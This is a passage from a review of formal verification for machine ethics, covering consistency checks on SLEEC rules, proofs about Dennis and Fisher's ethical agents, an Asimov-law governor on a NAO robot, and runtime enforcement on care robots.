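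The second family of methods checks the whole set of rules at once. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool by Feng and colleagues, translates the rules into a version of first-order logic in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time attached. If no trace satisfies the resulting formulas, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to find and highlight the clauses that caused the problem. If the rules are insufficient to prevent a harm, the tool displays a trace in which that harm occurs.

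The difference matters for the redundant curtain rule. Neither the duty to announce nor the duty to open the curtains after an announcement implies, on its own, the duty to open them within 30 minutes. The two together do, so a tool that compares rules in pairs would miss the redundancy. An advantage of the process algebra is that engineers can later use the same translation to check a robot's design against the rules, which is why Getir Yaman and colleagues chose it.

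### The fall and the smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues describe how both methods apply to the ALMI care robot. The process-algebra method finds that the ban on calling for four minutes after a refusal conflicts with the duty to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

Their text says that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but the rules in their table conflict only if it sounds within two. Suppose the fall happens at minute 0, so the ban runs from minute 0 to minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute a, the robot has from minute a to minute a + 2 to call. It has no permitted time to call if this whole period lies inside the ban, which happens when a + 2 ≤ 4, or a ≤ 2. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call in time.

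The alarm can also sound shortly before the fall. If it does and the robot has not yet called, only part of the two minutes remains, and the ban covers that part.

| Alarm sounds | Time left to call | Four-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ minutes before the fall | Minute 0 to ½ | Conflict | Conflict |
| 1 minute after the fall | Minute 1 to 3 | Conflict | Robot can call once the ban ends |
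| 3 minutes after the fall | Minute 3 to 5 | Robot can call after minute 4 | No overlap |

Shortening the ban to one minute, as Calinescu and colleagues propose, therefore solves the problem when the alarm follows the fall, but the rules still conflict if the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not called by the time the user refuses. A robot that always called immediately would avoid this conflict, but the rules allow it to wait. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a safeguard in the running robot that lets a smoke alarm override the ban. This would remove the remaining conflict, but their repaired rules do not include it.

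The whole-set method identifies the unconscious-user problem as a case of over-restrictiveness. Suppose the robot's purpose is to call support within four minutes when an unresponsive person is on the floor. Such a person cannot assent, so the original rule bans the call throughout those four minutes, and no trace satisfies both the rules and the purpose. The repaired rule applies the ban only to responsive users, so the engineers must also make the robot check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction.

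The repaired rules also leave a gap. If the user refuses help and then loses consciousness, her refusal has already cancelled the duty to call. The ban ends after a minute, but no rule then requires a call, so a robot that does nothing complies with every rule. An insufficiency check would find this gap, provided someone had listed leaving her without help as a harm.

### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine real-world projects, including the ALMI robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each project in less than a minute on a laptop, and the people who wrote the rules judged whether each fault it reported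 was real.

| Fault | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |

These figures add up to 68 real faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and the repair data cover 63. The figure of 62 may come from subtracting the six spurious faults from a total that already excluded them.

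The manual review probably explains why the tool found no outright conflicts. Situational conflicts are much harder to spot by eye. Each one involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures describing the robot's surroundings.

More than half of the real faults were insufficiencies, and every project had at least one. All the spurious reports were also of insufficiencies, because the teams had described some harms too broadly. Deciding which reports were spurious took substantial discussion. In one case, the tool showed that the rules allowed patients to disconnect the sensors that monitored their health, and the team had to work out whether that was bad.

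Repairing the faults took 87 changes to the rules. The teams added a rule in 60% of cases, refined one in 23%, deleted one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. They also defined 15 new events or measures, and left one fault unresolved because it was too complex. The self-driving car started with 19 rules and gained 20 more. Each addition can introduce new conflicts, so a team has to run the checks again after every round of repairs.

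The results are good evidence that careful experts overlook faults that a program can find in seconds. They are weaker evidence of how useful the tool would be to others, because everyone who wrote the rules was also a co-author of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept the rule-writers separate from the tool's developers but did not compare the tool with another method.

### Explaining and repairing faults

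The rule-writers wanted more help fixing their rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight people, including a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, used the first version of the tool. This study also produced 233 rules, but the paper reports only 40 faults and does not explain why the count differs from the earlier paper's. The participants had three main complaints. The tool did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess what was wrong. For each situational conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered. For each insufficiency, it showed how the harm could happen but not which rules were relevant.

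A new version has an editor like those that programmers use, which fixes typing problems, and it removes more than 80% of the measure values from reports on situational conflicts. In a trial, a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all resolved faults faster with the new version. However, each person worked on different projects with the two versions, and the new editor's automatic completion also saved time. For insufficiencies, the new version lists the rules that mention the relevant events. The list helped when it had three rules but not much when it had nine.

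Large language models can explain a fault in plain English. The process-algebra tools report a conflict as a list of event names followed by a series of tocks, which a lawyer would find hard to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives this list to a language model, together with the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes a scenario in which the rules conflict and suggests two repairs.

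Kleijwegt and colleagues tried this with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair each of two deliberately faulty rule sets. In the first round, both groups used the model and resolved all four problems, one group in half the time. In the second round, without the model, both ran out of time after resolving two. Practice should have made the second round easier, although tiredness could have made it harder. Two groups are too few for firm conclusions. Participants also complained that some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

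A checker catches syntax errors and can confirm that a suggested repair removes the conflict. But a conflict between two rules usually has several repairs, which favour different people or values, and the checker accepts any of them. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) try to make the choice between repairs visible. They record the value or purpose behind each rule, so that people can trace a conflict back to it.

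Their example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a situational conflict when the patient restricts her consent while the system is tracking her outdoors. Her new consent settings require the tracking to stop, but that defeats the purpose of monitoring her. The record shows that one rule serves her autonomy and the other serves the detection of emergencies. Silva Junior and colleagues leave the decision to the people involved and propose recording their reasons.

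### Unlisted harms and unexplained words

An empty set of rules passes four of the five checks because it contains no conflicts or redundancies and forbids nothing useful. It can fail only the insufficiency check, and only if somebody has supplied a list of harms. A clean result therefore depends heavily on that list, and the check misses any harm that nobody listed, such as abandoning a user who refuses help and then passes out.

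The tools also treat each event name as an arbitrary symbol, unrelated to any other, so they can miss conflicts that depend on what the names mean. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning under the same condition. A muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but the checker reports no conflict because it treats muting and warning as unrelated events.

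Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used a language model to supply the missing connections. For every pair of events, they asked it whether the two excluded each other, whether one included the other, and whether one had to come first. They asked similar questions about measures. A program then removed answers that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the rest.

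The model proposed 103 connections for the same nine projects, and most of the reviewers accepted 53 of them. Its accuracy varied widely. For the hospital triage system, 15 of its 20 suggestions were correct, but for the self-driving car, only 6 of 25 were. With the accepted connections added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 new faults. Seven were redundancies and six were conflicts, a kind of fault the first study had not found in any project. Five of the six conflicts were in the triage system.

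So the earlier proofs that no rules conflicted held only for the symbols, not for the robots. Adding the connections reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows how many the model and its reviewers missed. The model was also told to look only for connections between two events or between two measures, so finding those between an event and a measure was left to people.

In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues compared ways of writing rules. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the abilities of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules without automatic checks. These rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for a health-monitoring app without a set method. Their rules had no conflicts but covered fewer of the system's abilities. Being thorough seems to create conflicts, so finding none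 in a short list of rules may only mean that the list leaves a lot out. Both pairs also wrote rules using the full method with automatic checks. They removed all the faults in at most three rounds, but this took at least twice as long.

### Consequences of rules for self-driving cars

People can also judge rules by working out what follows from them. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye. Its designers say there would be no accidents if every car followed these rules.

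Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. In this logic, each action open to a car leaves a set of possible futures, and each future has a value. An action is optimal unless some other action is better whatever the other drivers do. A car ought to ensure something if all its optimal actions guarantee it.

Two of the rules were too vague to translate. One requires cars to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other requires them to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. Even the rule against hitting a car from behind has at least two readings. If it means that a car ought to ensure that no such collision happens, the duty disappears once a collision is inevitable. If it means that a car ought not to deliberately cause one, the duty remains, and the car fulfils it automatically.

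The rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken" caused more trouble. In the first translation, each car ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or all the others have given way. If a car skids on a wet road and cannot stop, it cannot meet the first condition, so the translation implies that it ought to make all the others give way, which it has no power to do.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this with a duty not to proceed if the car has not been granted right of way. The new version no longer mentions the other drivers. But "if not granted, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "either granted or do not proceed", so the same argument seems to apply, and a skidding car would still have an unreasonable duty to ensure that it has right of way. They also noticed that every car could obey the rule by waiting forever, so they added a duty for all the cars, as a group, to let one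 of them go.

Their most serious finding is that RSS permits a self-driving car to help cause accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve itself. But if it suddenly cuts across two lanes, it may startle another driver into hitting a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as permitting a car not to refrain from helping to cause such an accident, and in Horty's logic, not refraining from something one could avoid is the same as doing it. This permission is an insufficiency in the sense used for SLEEC rules.

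This conclusion depends on treating a statement about responsibility as a permission. Mobileye could reply that a car can be blameless for a collision without being permitted to provoke it. The proof cannot settle that disagreement because it assumes the statement is a permission.

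## Proving that an ethical reasoner follows its rules

Consistent rules don't help if the program that applies them chooses wrongly. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by isolating the component that makes a machine's ethical decisions and proving properties of that component alone. Many of the proofs come from a group around Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Liverpool.

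### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

The group writes its decision-making components as BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agents. The philosopher Michael Bratman described practical reasoning in these terms, and programmers turned the idea into a family of programming languages. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, along with its plans for reaching them. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, picks a rule whose condition matches its beliefs and goals, and carries out the steps in that rule.

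Such an agent suits model checking because everything it knows about the world arrives as a list of beliefs. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of an agent with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. The sensors can produce only four combinations of these beliefs, so a checker can run the program on all four and confirm that the agent always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. If the path rule came first and the agent used the first rule that applied, the checker would find a counterexample in which the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, and keeps going.

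The group's tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), does this automatically. It runs the agent in a modified Java virtual machine and supplies one of the possible inputs whenever the agent takes in information from outside. When the run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, the tool goes back to the last input and supplies a different one, until it has tried them all.

Most model checkers examine a model of a program, and that model may contain mistakes. AJPF is a program model checker, so it examines the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF does this before the agent goes into use, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But the properties AJPF checks are about the agent's beliefs. One example in the paper is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. An agent with a faulty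 position sensor could satisfy this property while in the wrong place.

### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before choosing one. They called the part that does this a consequence engine. In their scenario, a human is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may get in the human's way to prevent a fall.

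Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their version has two steps:

1. Simulate every action available to the robot, and record what would happen to the humans and to the robot.
2. Give each outcome a harm score: 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Add up the humans' scores for each action and keep only the actions with the lowest total. Then do the same for the robot, using only the actions that are left.

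The order in the second step, humans before robots, is the order of precedence. If several actions survive both rounds, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. A case with three actions might look like this:

| Action | Harm to human | Harm to robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards the goal | 10 | 0 | Rejected in the human round |
| Block the human's way, then fall in | 4 | 14 | Rejected in the robot round |
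| Block the human's way | 4 | 4 | Selected |

Because the engine considers damage to the robot only after it has compared the outcomes for humans, no amount of damage to the robot can outweigh even slight harm to a human. For example, the robot would go into the hole to save someone from a minor bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions to this order or make the severity of an outcome depend on context.

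They tested the engine on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in this model they sometimes did. In some runs, the hole lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall, so the robot would have fallen in before reaching her. Dennis and colleagues therefore used AJPF to prove a narrower claim for each of the two humans: if the robot believes the human is in danger and has a safe path to her, she never falls.

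The claim need not have held for both humans. If both approach the hole at once, the robot has to choose which one to save. Whenever that happened on this grid, the hole was between the robot and the second human, so there was no safe path to her and the claim did not apply. This was because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. If it had chosen at random among equally good squares, the result would have been different.

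To find out how often the humans fell, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875, even though the robot provably saves anyone it can safely reach. Winfield's physical robots had produced very different figures. Those robots could not cross the arena in a single step, and the ones playing the humans walked steadily towards the hole instead of moving at random.

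A further check used no grid. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored every one. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. It also proved that the engine sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative puts the human or the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision.

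These last results are more useful because they do not depend on where the hole is or how people move. However, the proof assumes that the simulation is correct. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless step that leaves it with only harmful ones. Finally, AJPF checked a new Java program that filters the actions in rounds, not the Python code on Winfield's robots. The Python code combined the considerations into a single weighted score.

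### An emergency landing

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied a similar idea to an uncrewed aircraft. They assumed that the aircraft behaves ethically in normal conditions because engineers have already tested or verified its usual decisions. In an emergency it may need a planning program, which is much harder to verify. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the planner labels each plan with the collisions it might cause and the rules of the air it would break. The proofs are about the agent, named Ethan, that then chooses among the labelled plans.

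Ethan's choice depends on an ethical policy, which consists of a finite set of principles and an order that ranks violations of them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the policy for an emergency landing. It has four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage yourself (f₃), and do not damage property (f₄). They write the order as

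f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁

Here, ">" means "is less unethical to violate than", so damaging property is the least serious violation and harming people is the most serious.

To compare two plans, Ethan ignores the principles that both would violate and looks at each plan's worst remaining violation. The plan with the more serious one is worse. If they are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse, and a plan that violates something is always worse than one that violates nothing. In one of Dennis's examples, an aircraft on a runway can turn left and damage itself and some airport equipment, turn right and damage itself and perhaps hit people, or continue and perhaps hit a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so Ethan ignores that damage when comparing them. Hitting people is more serious than damaging equipment, so the aircraft turns left.

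In the emergency landing, the aircraft may have up to four sites:

| Site | Principle violated | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Best |
| Empty public road | f₄, property | Joint second |
| Field with overhead power lines | f₄, property | Joint second |
| Field containing people | f₁, people | Worst |

The checker varied which sites were available. There are 15 possible combinations with at least one landing site. The policy picks the empty field in the eight combinations that include it. In six of the others, it picks the road or the power lines, and it ranks them equally if both are available. In the last combination, the aircraft lands in the field containing people, because that is the only site and the agent has to select some plan. Dennis and Fisher report that the aircraft behaved as they wanted, for example by landing on the road only when it had no empty field.

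This check could catch a reversed order. An engineer who read ">" as "is worse to violate than" would enter the policy in reverse, and an aircraft with no empty field available would then choose the people over the road. The group also proved a more general property, that Ethan violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse under its policy, by giving the checker anonymous plans with every combination of violations. An aircraft with the reversed policy would still pass that test, since it would be following its policy. In a third set of checks, they kept the plans fixed and varied whether each one succeeded when the aircraft tried it.

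Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner fails to label the field as containing people, Ethan can land on them without contradicting the theorem. Drechsler and Plump describe the same weakness in their program for giving advice, which ranks emotional pressure on a user below a plain statement of the facts only if another component has classified the pressure as manipulative.

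The labels are also all-or-nothing, like those in Drechsler and Plump's table, so the policy treats a small risk to one walker the same as a large risk to a crowd. The aircraft study used no physical aircraft, and a later paper that shares two of its authors calls the verified system "entirely hypothetical".

### A governor with Asimov's laws

In the later paper, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to bring the proof closer to a real robot. They wrote their ethical component in Python, like the rest of the robot's controller, and built a translator that automatically converts it into a form AJPF can check.

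Arkin's governor could only judge actions that the controller proposed. Bremner and colleagues wanted a robot that would also step in when doing nothing would let somebody get hurt. Their ethical layer simulates the tasks that the controller suggests, and if all of them would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept her. A decision module then picks the best task according to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

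1. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm.
2. It must obey humans, unless that conflicts with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first or second law.

They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and they say openly that the laws are not a good code of ethics.

When a human has given an order, the module compares two tasks by how far from danger each would keep the human. If they are equal, it compares how close each would bring the robot to where the human sent it. If they are equal on that too, it compares how far from danger each would keep the robot. If they are still tied, it chooses the task with less walking when the human is close to danger, and otherwise the one that gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point. In most of the trials, any two tasks that kept the human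 at least 1.5 metres from danger counted as equally good under the first law.

For the proof, Bremner and colleagues replaced the simulator with an environment that returned every possible ranking of the tasks. With two tasks there are three possible results under each law: task A is better, task B is better, or they are equal. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rankings, and the checker combined these with every result for the tie-breakers and with whether the human was close to danger. It proved three properties, each in less than a minute:

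- The module never selects a task that is worse for the human's safety than the alternative.
- If it selects the task that is worse for obedience, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- If it selects the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would be worse for the human's safety or for obedience.

The property about the robot's own safety corresponds to the third law and is easy to confirm by hand. The robot's safety counts only when the tasks are equal under the first two laws, so a task that is worse for the robot can be chosen only if it is better under one of those laws. The checker verifies that the program works this way.

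The formula printed in the paper for the third law mentions the human's danger where it should mention the robot's, so it covers only cases in which the selected task is worse for the human than the alternative. The first law already excludes those cases, so the formula would pass no matter how the program treated the robot's safety. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's explanation and a later summary by Dennis and Fisher both give the intended version. A misplaced bracket in the 2015 paper's formula about safe paths has a similar effect. As printed, that formula applies only to runs in which the human is in danger throughout, and there are no such runs. A checker reports success even for a formula that applies to no cases, so anyone who relies on such a proof needs to read the exact formula that went into the tool.

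Three tasks were much harder to check than two. Each of the three laws requires comparing three pairs of tasks, and each comparison has three possible outcomes, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 rankings before the tie-breakers. Bremner and colleagues stopped the check after a week. They then excluded circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each of the three proofs took about three days. They also proved that, with this restriction, the module always selects a task. Without it, the module can fail to select one, because no task in a circle is best. They argue informally that distances in real space cannot produce a circle, and suggest that a monitor could detect violations of such assumptions while the robot runs.

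The computer-checked proof covers three tasks, which Bremner and colleagues consider sufficient because the planner adds three. But in their rescue trials the module compared five: two destinations from the controller and three interception points. The argument by hand works for any number of tasks, so the design is probably sound, but the computer-checked proof does not cover the five tasks compared in the trials.

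This governor ran on a physical robot, a small humanoid called NAO, so its proof is closer to a real machine than the earlier ones, but two gaps remain. First, AJPF checked a Java model of the Python component, because Python has no complete formal definition for a translator to follow, and it treated the rest of the controller as a source of arbitrary inputs. Second, the simulator models the human as someone who walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. If a real person turns round or pushes past the robot, she can walk into danger even though the robot keeps all three laws, as proved.

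### Checking a robot's design against SLEEC rules

The agent proofs cover choices between options at a single moment. Whether a robot follows a SLEEC rule with a deadline also depends on how long its other activities take, so engineers have to check the rule against a design of the robot's behaviour over time.

Calinescu and colleagues describe how this works for the ALMI care robot, using a method from Getir Yaman and colleagues. Engineers draw the control software as a diagram in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the process algebra also used for the rules. A model checker can then look for a trace of the design that the rules do not allow.

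The usual ways of comparing two such processes are unsuitable because they do not separate what a robot does from the information it needs. Suppose a rule applies when the temperature passes some threshold. The robot needs the temperature, but it does not need its own thermometer if it can get the reading from the house. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore defined a new kind of conformance that gives special treatment to measures, which are the values a robot looks up.

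The faulty design, in which the robot finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency, produces a counterexample that ends like this:

`HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport`

Each tock is one minute, so the call comes a minute too late. The user's answer is part of the evidence because a refusal would have cancelled the duty to call, so the delay would have broken no rule.

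Once a diagram passes, other tools can translate it into code for a simulator or a robot. If the translation is faithful, the proof also applies to the working software, but it does not guarantee the timing of the physical machine. Engineers supply the times in the diagram, so a robot that takes longer than expected to put down a pan of water could break the rule even though its design was verified. The model's clock also starts when the robot registers the fall rather than when the user falls. Calinescu and colleagues list timing among the open problems, partly because consent can last for days or weeks while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second.

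### Fairness, context and risk

Formal methods can also test systems that do not reason about ethics. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) examined a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They wrote requirements for fairness and explainability in a logic that combines obligation with time, then used an automated theorem prover to test whether the systems met them. Both failed some of the requirements on fairness and non-discrimination.

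This result differs from the robot proofs because the requirements apply to each system as a whole, and the prover works from logical statements about the system's behaviour, not from its code. The finding therefore depends on whether those statements are accurate and on the definition of fairness that Priya T.V. and Rao chose. It applies more directly to the real world, though, because these systems have no sensors or motors and affect people through their predictions. It is also easier to prove that a system breaks a rule than that it keeps one, since known violations are enough to prove a breach, while a proof of compliance would have to cover people the system has not yet assessed.

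Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a simplified model of an autonomous machine in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and check it using computation tree logic. This logic can distinguish between what happens in every possible future and what happens in at least one. For example, it can express the requirement that in every state the machine can reach, at least one next step is not forbidden. Such a check would address a limitation of the consequence engine, which evaluates only one action ahead.

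A 2026 paper by the same two researchers applies their approach to an uncrewed aircraft. According to Drechsler and Plump, it also considers settings with several agents and changes in the environment. Such changes matter because an action that is permissible over open fields may be forbidden over a town. The labels "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" are inputs to the check, like the labels on Ethan's plans. The result therefore applies to an aircraft only if somebody has classified its actions correctly and the model includes the changes the aircraft will encounter.

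The last of the recent studies, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), checks decisions based on risk. In its example, a patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition from 0 to 10, converts the ratings into fuzzy categories such as "low" or "high", and works out the risk of physical harm. It accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

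Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between circles through bars. Here each circle stands for a statement, such as "the risk is low", and each bar stands for a rule that leads from some statements to another. They follow the tokens to look for missing rules, contradictions, loops and duplicates. They found no errors in the case study's 12 simple rules. This is easy to confirm for the rules that determine risk, because three levels of severity and three of mental condition make nine combinations, and each appears in exactly one rule.

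Like the checks for SLEEC conflicts, these are checks on the rules. The net passed them all but left out an important factor, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi found this omission when they compared the net with a reference model, which domain experts are meant to supply. They added the factor and then ran the reasoning on two test cases.

In the first case, a patient is severely ill (certainty 0.9) and in a bad mental state (0.8). The net multiplies the lower value by the rule's certainty, 0.9, which gives 0.72 for "the risk is high". The reference model requires more than 0.70, so the net passes. In the second case, the illness is of medium severity (0.9), the patient's mental state is good (0.8), and the long-term consequences are medium (0.8). The reference model requires a certainty above 0.70 that the robot should try again later. The net gives 0.8 ×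 0.8 = 0.64, so it fails.

Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model contains errors that need correcting. Reaching "try again later" takes two rules, each with a certainty of 0.8. Their published method multiplies by both, but their calculation includes only one. Including both gives about 0.51. Even if the robot were completely certain of all three facts, the result would be only 0.64, so no patient in this situation could meet the requirement. To fix this, somebody has to raise the certainty of a rule or lower the threshold, and the net provides no basis for choosing between them. Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that calculates risk, and no robot has yet used the rules with a patient.

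## Testing rules on running robots and AI agents

Proofs about an ethical reasoner assume that its information is correct and, usually, that its actions succeed. Experiments on running systems can expose problems such as noisy sensor readings, motor delays, and language models that misread the situation they have to judge.

### One human or two

In 2014 Alan Winfield and his colleagues tested their consequence engine on small, simple robots called e-pucks. One robot ran the engine while driving to a target, and others played humans heading for a hole. To rescue one of these "humans", the first robot had to drive at it, so that the other robot's built-in collision avoidance would make it turn aside.

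With one human, the robot succeeded every time. Dennis and colleagues report that with two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. It never fell into the hole itself.

The robot rarely saved both humans because it lacked the time. Whether it could reach the second depended on which human moved first and on random variation in the robots' movements. But lack of time doesn't fully explain the runs in which it saved neither, because it could always save a human who was alone. The cause is probably how the robot chose its actions. It scored each action on progress towards the target, danger to itself, danger to the humans and closeness to them, then took the one with the highest total. When two humans are in similar danger, the scores for helping each of them are close. A small change in position can then reverse the robot's choice while it is on its way, and it may reach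 neither in time.

The later proof on a grid could not have revealed this, because the robot in that model crossed any distance in one step.

### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Winfield's robot considered ethics whenever it chose an action. Runtime enforcement instead gives this job to separate software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, published in April 2026, describes a system of this kind called SLEEC@run.time. Its test case is the robot that coaches diabetes patients, which has nine SLEEC rules. One of them applies during a training session when the patient is not exercising:

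| What else is true | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| She did fewer repetitions than expected | Encourage her |
| She did too few, and the robot has already encouraged her | Ask her on its screen how she wants to continue |
| All of this, and the exercises have caused physical problems | Tell her the session is suspended, and alert a nurse |

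Suppose a patient has stopped early and the robot has already encouraged her, but she has no physical problems. The software deals with this in a loop of four steps:

1. Monitor: it collects data from the robot's camera and the patient's smartwatch, and turns them into the conditions that appear in the rules, such as "not exercising" or "fewer repetitions than expected".
2. Analyse: it passes these conditions to a formal model of the rules, which works out which clause applies.
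3. Plan: the model returns the obligation in that clause, which here is to ask the patient how she wants to continue.
4. Execute: the software translates the obligation into tasks, such as displaying a question, and the robot does these before anything else it had planned.

The formal model is an abstract state machine, a program in which each step consists of "if … then" updates. It runs on a separate server. Experts can replace the rules while the robot is working, so someone has to decide who has that authority.

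### What the 750 tests compared

To test the system, the researchers generated 750 situations by giving random values to the conditions in the rules. A test program on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, stood in for the coaching robot's sensors and motors. The enforcement software ran on a workstation and communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. In all 750 cases, the software returned the expected obligation.

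The average delay between a change in conditions and the arrival of the obligation was 76.1 milliseconds, and the longest was 104. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds on average, and processing and passing messages between programs took the rest.

A further experiment used 110 artificial rule sets, each containing 10 to 60 rules with 2 to 20 clauses per rule. Evaluation time grew slightly faster than the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. This matters little at present, because the largest published set that the researchers compared has 39 rules, and an artificial set of about that size took 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

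These results are convincing about speed, but the perfect score is weaker evidence of ethical behaviour, because the expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the software implements. The score shows that the software follows that interpretation, which can still be wrong.

In the exercise rule, for example, the exceptions are nested, so each one counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. If a patient hurts herself, stops early and has not yet received encouragement, the rule makes the robot encourage her. If she hurts herself but has completed her repetitions, the robot shows her the next exercise a minute later. Either response would count as a pass. In the rule language of Calinescu and colleagues, where the last true exception decides, the same words would make the robot suspend the session and call a nurse.

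The researchers chose this order to avoid interrupting a session when the patient merely lacks motivation. They say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules. But the mealtime rule has the same structure. If a patient is not ready to eat, the rule requires an alert about the risk of dangerously low blood sugar only if she is also asleep and in the REM stage.

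The paper concludes that the enforcement always returned the system to an "ethics-respectful" state, meaning one in which no rule is triggered. It assumes that the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, a robot can still appear ethics-respectful.

Four academics reviewed the rules in interviews. All worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC rules, and none took part as a nurse or a patient. Their feedback improved the rules. One pointed out that a patient may want the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm, so the robot now asks permission to keep it open. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent protects the patient's autonomy or simply follows the law.

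Finally, the researchers tried the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which showed exercises and asked for input when the rule required it. The prototype did not implement time limits, so they could not test the one-minute rest.

### Filtering the moves of a trained agent

Unlike the coaching robot's software, a system trained by reinforcement learning has no explicit conditions for the rules to refer to. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This training produces a policy, a function that selects an action in each situation. One way to add ethical rules is to restrict the actions the policy can choose from, without changing the policy itself.

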